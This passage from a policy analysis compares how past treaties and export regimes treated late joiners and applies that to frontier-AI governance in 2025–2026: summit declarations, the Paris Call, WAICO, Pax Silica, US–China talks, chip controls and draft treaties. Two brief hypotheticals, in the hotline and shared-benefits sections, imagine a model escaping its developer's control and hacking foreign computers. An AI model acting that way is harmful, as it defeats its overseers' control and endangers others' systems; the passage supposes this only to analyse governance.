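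Neither side tested whether harsher terms provoke breaches, because every signatory accepted the same duty. But the screening argument suggests that a heavy entry burden can improve compliance, and the earlier model gives the same result once states differ in how much they value membership. A state's stake is its gain per period from being a member, V − C − O. With an entry burden of 5, every state with a stake of at least 0.5 joins, and the least committed of them resists temptations only up to 0.5 × 9 × 0.5 = 2.25. With an entry burden of 25, only states with a stake of at least 2.5 join, and all of them resist temptations up to 11.25.

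A lasting burden does not screen states in this way. It reduces every state's stake, so some stay out, but with an entry price of 5 the least committed member still has a stake of 0.5 and resists only 2.25. Founders who want reliable members should therefore prefer a high entry price, though it may keep out the states whose conduct they most want to change.

### The Montreal Protocol made joining cheaper

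The founders of the Montreal Protocol combined a penalty for outsiders with easier terms for poor countries. Members had to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from countries outside the treaty. These chemicals were then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years.

China and India still stayed out. They had more than a third of the world's people and expected to build large numbers of refrigerators. They argued that rich countries had done the damage and should pay for the more expensive substitutes.

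In London in June 1990, members replaced a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 2000 with a complete phase-out. They also extended the trade ban to exports and set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Developing countries hold half the seats on its board, and a contested decision needs a majority of both rich and developing members. The amended treaty states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this aid and on access to technology. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

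In the model's terms, the trade ban lowered O, while the fund and the grace period lowered C. Nobody can say how much each measure contributed. The treaty had included the threat of trade restrictions since 1987 and neither country had joined, but the first ban took effect only in 1990.

Downs and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as an example of a shallow treaty, because most of the early emissions cuts came before governments had ratified it. This criticism fits the rich founders of 1987 better than it fits China and India, whose use of CFCs was still growing when they joined and who later had to close factories.

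Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the Montreal Protocol, and members have cut their use of the chemicals it controls by about 99 per cent. One of the worst early failures to comply was by a founder, Russia, which had taken over the Soviet Union's obligations. It kept making CFCs after the 1996 deadline for industrialised countries, and foreign donors paid to help close its factories. China, which joined later, stopped nearly all its production in 2007, more than two years ahead of its deadline.

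Some Chinese companies then cheated. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that global emissions of CFC-11, which is used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, even though reported production was close to zero. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese foam makers told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

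China's government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their level before the increase. Profit explains the violations better than resentment of the treaty does, since China had joined on generous terms. Those terms gave the government a reason to comply, but its companies could still profit from cheating. Scientists abroad noticed the problem before Beijing acted on it.

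### The Financial Action Task Force made staying out expensive

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its recommendations are not a treaty, and most of the governments expected to follow them had no part in writing them. In 2000 and 2001 the Task Force blacklisted 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, nearly all of them non-members. Members told their banks to take special care in dealing with those on the list. By October 2006, all 23 had changed their laws and practices enough to be removed.

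Julia Morse explains this pressure in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). Banks treat the Task Force's lists as information about risk, so they delay payments, ask more questions or stop doing business with a listed country, often without an order from any government. Morse finds that listing led significantly more countries to criminalize terrorist financing. Some of these countries might have improved anyway, since the Task Force lists countries because their laws are weak, but the banks' reaction plausibly explains why listing speeds up reform.

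Unlike most penalties, this one puts little burden on those who impose it. Banks usually drop risky customers to protect themselves, so Task Force members don't have to agree on sanctions or maintain them.

A shell company has no real business, and criminals can hide money behind one if nobody knows who owns it. The Task Force's rules are meant to ensure that the authorities can find the owner. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how firms that set up companies behave in practice. They posed as 21 fictional consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They varied the emails at random. Some appeared to come from harmless customers, and others from possible corrupt officials or financiers of terrorism. Some mentioned the international rules, and others offered extra money for confidentiality.

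Forty-eight per cent of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent did not ask for any. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more careful, and offering extra money made them less careful. On average, a customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to find one that would set up an untraceable company, compared with about 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. Firms in Jersey and the Cayman Islands followed the rules very well, while firms in the United States were among the worst.

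The researchers randomized the emails but not which countries were tax havens, so their experiment is strong evidence about the effect of offering money and weaker evidence about why havens did better. Havens earn much of their income from offshore business and had a great deal to lose from a blacklist, so many had begun to license and inspect the firms that set up companies, which most American states had not done. In 2016 the Task Force gave the United States its lowest rating on the rule about company ownership, which the United States had helped write, but did not blacklist it. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners.

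Critics reply that blacklists mainly produce laws that have little effect in practice, and the Task Force's own figures support them. It reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But 97 per cent of the 120 countries it had assessed in more depth had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. The shell-company experiment answers part of this criticism, because it measured what firms did and found that many, at least in havens, asked for documents. Asking for documents is not enough to stop crime, since a launderer can send someone else's passport.

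### What late joiners did after they got in

The table lists these cases alongside those from the WTO and the two suppliers' groups. It covers late joiners whose conduct after joining is reasonably well known. "Ordinary" means the state accepted the same continuing duties as other members.

| Late joiner | One-off burden | Lasting burden | Voice in the rules | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
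| China, WTO, 2001 | Overhaul of trade laws | Many special duties | Part of consensus | Carries out most specific rulings but keeps a state-led economy |
| Argentina, South Africa and Brazil, Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1994–96 | Inspection of all nuclear material; South Africa also disarmed | Ordinary | Veto | No known serious breach |
| China, Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2004 | Almost none | Ordinary | Veto | Kept selling reactors to Pakistan |
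| South Africa, MTCR, 1995 | End of missile and launcher programmes | Ordinary | Veto | Has not revived them |
| Russia, MTCR, 1995 | End of engine technology sale to India | Ordinary | Veto | Russian entities helped Iran's missile programme in the late 1990s |
| Ukraine, MTCR, 1998 | End of turbine sale to Iran | Ordinary | Veto | Illegal sales of cruise missiles to Iran and China around 2001 |
| South Korea, MTCR, 2001 | Almost none | Special limit on its own missiles until 2021 | Veto | Negotiated higher limits before building longer-range missiles |
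| India, MTCR, 2016 | Almost none | Ordinary | Veto | No known serious breach |
| China and India, Montreal Protocol, 1991–92 | Almost none | Phase-out, with extra time and aid | Developing countries hold half the fund's board | Ended CFC production; some Chinese firms later cheated |
| Russia, Financial Action Task Force, 2003 | New laws to leave the blacklist | Ordinary | Part of consensus | Passed the laws; the Task Force suspended it in 2023 over the war in Ukraine |

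Harsh entry terms did not consistently lead late joiners to break the rules in these cases. China accepted far harsher terms at the WTO than at the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it has carried out WTO rulings more faithfully than it has followed the group's central rule. South Korea accepted a special limit for two decades. Russia and Ukraine had no special continuing duties in the missile regime and had a full say in its rules, yet missile technology still reached Iran from both countries, although it is unclear how much their governments knew.

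How much a state would lose by breaking the rules fits the record of compliance better than how harsh its entry terms were. WTO members can win the right to retaliate against a rule-breaker, South Korea relied on the United States for its defence, and banks avoid blacklisted countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not punish China, partly because China had a veto. The pattern also holds for states without a vote. Tax havens obeyed rules they had not written because they feared losing their banking business, while China's missile pledges were weakest when it had least to gain from Washington.

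There is less evidence that lasting burdens weaken compliance. It comes mainly from China's broad WTO promises about state companies, which were also the hardest to verify, so China might have neglected them even under milder entry terms. One-off burdens seem less likely to weaken compliance, but Argentina, Brazil and South Africa accepted theirs after changes at home had already made them willing to, and Russia and Ukraine show that accepting a burden to join does little to guarantee compliance later.

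Ten rows are a very small sample, and three of them include China. The founders adjusted the terms to suit each applicant, so no row shows the effect of the terms separately from the effect of the applicant's intentions. The last column records only discovered breaches, and breaches are much more likely to be discovered where rivals file complaints or scientists sample the air than where a supplier ships parts in secret.

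## Which groups of states are writing rules for frontier AI, and who is outside them?

It is too early to add an AI agreement to that record of late joiners. Most of the arrangements in place in December 2026 are too new for members to have broken them, and several require so little that a breach would be hard to recognise. But they already have insiders and outsiders, and some governments have moved between the two groups more than once in three years.

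### From Bletchley to Seoul to Paris

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there, as did the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the risks together and develop policies to address them. Signing required little of them, because the declaration contained no duty specific enough for one government to show that another had neglected it.

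China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the European Union signed. A Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, was nevertheless among the 16 companies that made voluntary promises there. Each company agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release any model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

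At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments and international bodies signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China signed, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

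Fifteen months after the first summit, Britain, which had hosted it, and the United States both refused to sign a statement that China accepted. This doesn't mean that China had become keener than the United States on frontier safety, because the Paris statement was mostly about access to AI, jobs and energy use. Britain and the United States also gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing, and the United States had changed presidents three weeks earlier. Signatures on such texts are weak evidence of what a government would accept if a rule seriously constrained it.

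### The Paris Call of November 2026

The declaration of 9 November 2026, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), returned to frontier models. Besides a common evaluation framework and the sharing of incident reports, it includes a commitment on responsibility. Signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, with independent outside evaluation. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Governments promise confidential channels through which whistleblowers, including company employees, can report dangers without losing their jobs.

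Reports differ on who signed Macron's Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Government.nl also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its list is probably the later one, though it omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that Stanciuc includes.

About 50 people took part in the meeting, many by video. They included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The US government did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Germany, India and South Korea are also missing from the Dutch list.

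CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc also points out that it contains no shared risk limits. Such a limit might require every developer to stop training a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The companies in Seoul had at least promised to set limits of their own. The Paris text cites those promises as groundwork, along with a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", but does not turn them into a common standard.

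The commitment to follow national standards is also weaker than it looks, because its content depends on governments that did not sign, such as the American one. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. An American company can therefore honour much of this commitment at home by following its own government's voluntary rules. The French and Canadian governments have no say in whether those rules become stricter.

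Unlike a state joining the WTO, a state that signs this non-binding text next year will accept the same words as the founders, with no negotiation and no extra duties. The founders can easily offer these terms while the promises are so general. If the signatories later agree on test results that should stop a release, they will have to decide whether a newcomer may sign before its developers can pass the tests.

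### A testing network and a treaty

The Paris signatories want to build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. These institutes are government bodies that test models. The network's ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name.

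The network does technical work. If two institutes test the same model on the same task, they may get different results because one gave it more attempts or better tools. Members have run joint tests to find such differences and agree on methods. They have no power to block a model's release, and membership does not oblige a government to act on a bad result. The Paris text suggests that the network could make evaluation methods easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions.

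China was not a founding member, and in early 2025 it set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The division matters more for testing than for a summit declaration, because the parties to an agreement limiting dangerous models must accept one another's measurements. If American and Chinese evaluators never work on the same tests, each government will have an easy reason to reject the other's findings.

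The Council of Europe's convention on AI makes much firmer legal demands. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) described it as the first legally binding global treaty on AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign, but signatories are bound to carry out the treaty only once they ratify it. The European Commission took a step towards ratification for the EU in June 2025 with its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

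Parties to the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must have a procedure for assessing risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that AI systems make about them, such as wrongly refusing a benefit. The duties apply to public authorities, but each party can choose whether to apply them directly to private companies or deal with companies by other means. The treaty exempts national defence entirely, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely leaves out research on unreleased systems, so it would do little about a developer training a dangerous model in secret.

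The convention also has the most demanding entry procedure of these arrangements. Members of the Council of Europe can sign, as can the European Union and the outside countries that helped write the text, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico. Any other state must wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Each party can therefore keep out a late joiner, just as each member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states "that share the same values". China did not help write the text, so it would need the consent of every party.

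### China builds an organisation

China responded by starting a body that any state could join. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and the UN Secretary-General attended.

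Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that 38 countries had signed by 9 November and that China's foreign ministry counts all of them as founding members. The ministry apparently does not treat states that signed a few weeks after the ceremony as late joiners, a distinction that would have had no practical effect because they accepted the same agreement.

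Most WAICO members are developing countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It repeats a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half the world's population, but current population figures suggest about two fifths, and well over a third of those people live in China. The members include Brazil and South Africa but not India.

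WAICO's agreement sets up a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai to carry them out. The Council can also admit observers and create working groups. SESEC reports that any state can join. WAICO's declared priorities are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and to support the UN's work on AI. The agreement mentions safety and reducing risks, but none of the published priorities would require a member to test a model, report an incident or limit training.

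For WAICO's members, C, the cost of complying, is close to zero. A poor country can join in the hope of getting training and cheap technology, and it takes on very few commitments that it could later break. As a treaty organisation, WAICO has a firmer legal basis than the Paris Call, but its members have so far promised less about frontier AI than the Paris signatories have. Its easy entry also screens no one out, unlike the IMF's conditions.

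The organisation is also still being set up. Beijing Daily reported that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, and the foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first to ratify. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still spoke of preparing the organisation and bringing it into operation. SESEC leaves open whether members will really influence its decisions or will mostly end up adopting standards that China leads. Who pays for the Secretariat will be an early sign of how much influence they have.

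WAICO responds to many governments' desire to build their AI capacity. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only kind of participant to rank building national AI capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. For a government whose universities cannot afford enough computing power, an offer of training may be worth more than a seat in talks about models it does not build.

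Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how different the new body is. They compared 15 international AI bodies and texts, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, the testing network and the Council of Europe convention. They recorded whom each admits and gave it points for how strongly its founding text emphasises several principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. They then calculated

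orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

A positive score means that a body puts more weight on national sovereignty and development, and a negative score means that it puts more weight on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN dialogue 0, Bletchley −1, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. Only WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative that preceded it had clearly positive scores and were also open to any state without a test of values. Guey and colleagues see this as a case of what Morse and Keohane described, in which dissatisfied states create a rival institution.

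The broad contrast is convincing, but the numbers look more precise than they are. The study dates from June 2026, a month before the signing, so it scored WAICO on its proposed design. It gave WAICO 1 out of 5 for organisation, partly because WAICO then lacked a charter and defined membership, both of which it now has. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which is a reason for someone elsewhere to repeat the coding, though it does not make the coding wrong.

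The formula also treats safety and development as opposites, so a body that cared intensely about both would score about the same as one that cared about neither. Guey and colleagues took both the entry rule and the principles largely from founding documents, so a text full of references to democratic values was likely to count as both strict on entry and strong on rights. Their finding that the two go together therefore partly reflects how such documents are written.

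### Pax Silica is not a safety agreement

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, rare earths and other things that AI depends on. Reports sometimes present it as the American counterpart to WAICO, but the two have different purposes. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth.

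Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 had ten signatories, according to both Radar Digital and *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Some of the confusion about the number comes from mixing up the declaration with Pax Silica as a whole, which has more than twice as many members. The declaration concerns sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chain security, and nothing in those aims would stop a signatory from training a dangerous model.

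China's foreign ministry responded that AI is a common asset of humanity, and that governments should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs. The newspaper added that shutting China out would raise costs and slow development everywhere. It also quoted a January analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, which found that Pax Silica still had no means of carrying out its principles. That began to change in July, when the State Department offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects, including a system to speed up trusted shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs.

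China's complaint about blocs is partly justified in the case of Pax Silica, which was formed to protect supply chains from China and so could hardly invite China to join. But China's absence from the group does not prove that the West has excluded it from AI safety rules. Pax Silica matters to safety agreements mainly because its members may one day control access to things that outside states need.

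### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

The two largest AI powers have meanwhile made a small arrangement of their own. After President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement gave the same month but was only one page long.

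Some have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that the governments did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each would have to tell the other. A hotline also works only if the government with bad news chooses to use it. If an American model escaped its developer's control and broke into a Chinese company's computers, Washington might prefer to investigate for a week before admitting anything, and the published terms do not forbid that.

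Even an imprecise channel between the US and Chinese governments could prevent more harm than a detailed one among states with no frontier developers. Tanner and colleagues cite estimates from the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

No other state has a way into the channel. Britain and France, which each hosted a summit, are outside it just as Lesotho is, and neither government in the channel has promised to share what it learns with them. If the two governments later turn the dialogue into rules on frontier models, they will be a founding coalition of two, and all other states will be asked to join afterwards.

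### When the largest powers are the outsiders

The table shows where the two powers stand in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | None |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | None |
| Testing network, 2024 | Founding member | Not a founding member | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Outside | Binding on states that ratify |
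| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | None |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | Leader | Outside | None |
| WAICO, 2026 | Outside | Leader | Treaty with few duties |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 2026 | Founder | Founder | Political promise |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | None |

Smaller states have been less selective. Kenya helped found the testing network and then signed the WAICO agreement. Georgia was among the first to sign the Council of Europe convention, and also joined WAICO. Kazakhstan entered Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July. Science and Technology Daily cites a September report by CSIS, which found that many middle powers are "joining everything" and not choosing sides. They can join several arrangements because none yet requires anything that another forbids. Doing so would be much harder for a government that had to choose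 between two incompatible testing standards, or that would lose its chip supplies for using Chinese models.

The UN is the only one of these forums open to all 193 of its member states. All of them could take part in the Geneva dialogue, and they will meet again in New York in May 2027. But the dialogue does not write binding rules, its mandate covers only that one further session, and the United States sent working-level officials. The scientific panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. The G20, whose presidency passes from the United States to the United Kingdom for 2027, is smaller and includes both the United States and China, so it may be a more practical place to get them to agree on a common text.

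The Paris Call reverses the usual position of founders and outsiders. The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group made most of the reactors that other countries wanted to buy, so outsiders had to satisfy them. The Paris governments have some capable developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, but all countries other than the United States and China together have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The Paris governments therefore cannot threaten to withhold frontier AI from the two states that lead in it. American companies signed without their government, as Zhipu did in Seoul, but a company can withdraw its promise whenever its managers or government change their minds.

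France's position in 1975, when the other nuclear suppliers had to make promises to get it to attend, is therefore a better guide to how the United States or China might join a stronger version of the Paris Call than India's long wait outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Washington or Beijing could ask for similar promises, such as a veto over new limits or an exemption for models already in training, and the Paris Call governments would find it difficult to refuse.

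## What could bring an excluded state into an AI safety agreement?

Founders who want an outside state to join can make membership more valuable, make the state worse off if it stays out, or convince it that it needs the agreement for its own safety. Published proposals involve chips, market access, shared benefits and, in one case, military force. The United States and China hold most of these means of influence, and neither has signed the Paris Call.

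### Chips and computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that relies on this limited supply. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that does not meet an international agency's safety rules. A country that later met the rules could buy again.

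The proposal depends on how concentrated the AI supply chain is. According to Belfield, many of its steps have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. These AI suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could run the scheme. Buyers also can't rely on stockpiles for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

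Belfield would start with a register that gives every advanced chip a number and records each sale. Auditors would then check at random that chips are at their registered locations. Later chips could help prove their location. An inspector would send a chip a coded message and time the reply, which would take longer if someone had moved the chip to another continent. Members would begin refusing sales to non-participants only after all this was in place.

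Having few suppliers makes it harder for a buyer to find another seller, but it also makes the agreement depend on each supplier. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, so the Netherlands could cripple the agreement by leaving it. A nuclear supplier with a dozen competitors could do far less damage by leaving.

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and it tightened the rules again in November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in data centres abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). The Commerce Department announced a rule against this on 16 November, while President Trump was on his way to meet President Xi in China (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). The rule took effect three days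 later (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

The US rule restricts AI chip exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Much of the burden is on third countries. The German news agency dpa-AFX names Singapore and Malaysia, whose data centres may now have to choose between Chinese customers and American chips (*Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, 2026).

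These controls on chip sales give an excluded state little reason to join a safety agreement, because they depend on where a customer is based and not on how it tests its models. A Chinese developer could follow every recommendation in the Paris Call and still be unable to buy the chips. Washington lifted its missile sanctions of the 1990s in return for promises, which at least gave China something to bargain for. Belfield makes a similar argument for the Secure Chips Agreement, which would give China a way to regain access to chips. But Washington would then have to sell its main rival the hardware for frontier AI, and American officials already disagree about how strictly to control sales.

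China can also make its own chips. In 2024 Belfield thought that a fully Chinese supply chain was "years if not decades away". In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that American pressure could speed up the switch to domestic chips. The newspaper has an interest in reporting that the controls will backfire, but the prediction is plausible. Still, Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that domestic ones are worse or scarcer. The controls probably still do China considerable harm, but there is no sign yet that this would make it accept foreign inspectors.

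Chips give founders more influence over countries that buy them in bulk and cannot make their own. Belfield thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent conditions on their access to chips. They could buy Chinese chips instead, or look for smugglers. Since 2024, the United States has been investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, as part of an inquiry into whether foreign companies diverted Nvidia chips to China.

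### Access to markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes trade as the main incentive for states to join. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. In one version, a certified country would license the training of any model that takes more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

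Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards. A foreign government keeps its sovereignty, but if it does not enforce the standards, the United States can bar its airlines from the American market.

Trager and colleagues also require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Penalties usually fail because each member would rather leave the punishing to others. Under this condition, a member would have to change its law to avoid punishing an outsider, and might lose its own certificate by doing so. In the earlier cost-benefit model, this raises q, the chance that a state suffers for cheating. However, if a major market left, the others would have to cut off much of their trade with it, and some might prefer to weaken the rule. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few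 key markets could set off a cascade.

The scheme is meant to make joining easy. A country without expert regulators could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. A country with frontier developers would inspect them itself, so that foreign inspectors could not steal the developers' secrets.

Any government with a large market can use access to that market as leverage, even if it has no frontier developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the European Union already bars AI systems that break its AI Act from its market.

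Enforcement would be difficult, though. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for banned chemicals but cannot tell which AI model helped design it. So many companies now use AI to write software that a strict import ban could cover much of world trade. A ban limited to AI services would be easier to enforce but would hurt outsiders less. Outsiders could also trade with one another, retaliate with their own restrictions, or pass the required laws and fail to enforce them, as many governments have done with money-laundering rules.

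### Benefits for members

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for AI safety agreements and found three kinds of incentive: joint research, sharing AI resources and technology, and trade. They consider sharing and trade the most promising. Sharing might appeal to the leading countries too, because it could win their companies new customers.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most ambitious version, a consortium that would run the world's only laboratory allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban such work everywhere else. The laboratory would begin with narrow scientific tools, such as systems for finding new medicines. Every member could benefit, because sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. More powerful systems, and the income from them, would come later if the laboratory could show that they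 were safe.

Hausenloy and colleagues want the founders to promise early on that any country may join. They expect this to attract states that would otherwise have no influence over AI. They admit that openness conflicts with security, since a larger and more varied staff gives spies more opportunities. They therefore propose letting many countries take part in the ban but only a few in the most advanced research. Late joiners might well see this as a repeat of the nuclear order, in which one group holds the technology and the other promises not to build it. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside.

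A benefit can only persuade a state to join if the founders are willing to withhold it from states that don't. Founders would do better to reserve computing time, financial help and access to models on their own servers for members, and to share incident warnings and most safety methods with everyone. If a model escapes its developer's control and starts breaking into foreign hospitals' computers, for example, the founders would be foolish not to warn a neighbour that hasn't signed, since the model could use that neighbour's computers to attack them. The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries is a good precedent for the financial help.

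Outsiders also need to believe that the benefits will last. In June 2026 the United States abruptly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. According to *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026), this massively disrupted foreign companies and governments that used them. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese models as a result. An agreement that promised access to American models would need protection against a repeat, such as a notice period or copies of the models held in another member country.

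### Pressure on states that refuse

The harshest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, under international monitoring. The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, each with a veto.

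The draft treats states that do not join ("non-Parties") much more severely than any of the older regimes did:

- Article I reserves for members the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.
- Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-Parties. Sales of chips between members have a presumption of approval.
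- Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

Except in emergencies, members would try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. A state that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not annex territory or try to change the attacked state's government. The Executive Council would review the action, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

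Scher and colleagues treat these threats as part of the appeal of joining. In their notes on Article VI, they describe being able to make and own chips without provoking a "protective response" as a positive incentive. In the cost-benefit model, the threats lower O, the value of staying outside. A state might then join and comply even though it preferred the world before the treaty, which is the situation Gruber describes.

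Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, so no country can have the right to opt out. That reasoning is hard to fault if they are right about the danger, but a treaty cannot remove the legal rights of states that never signed it. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many governments would deny that a training run is an armed attack.

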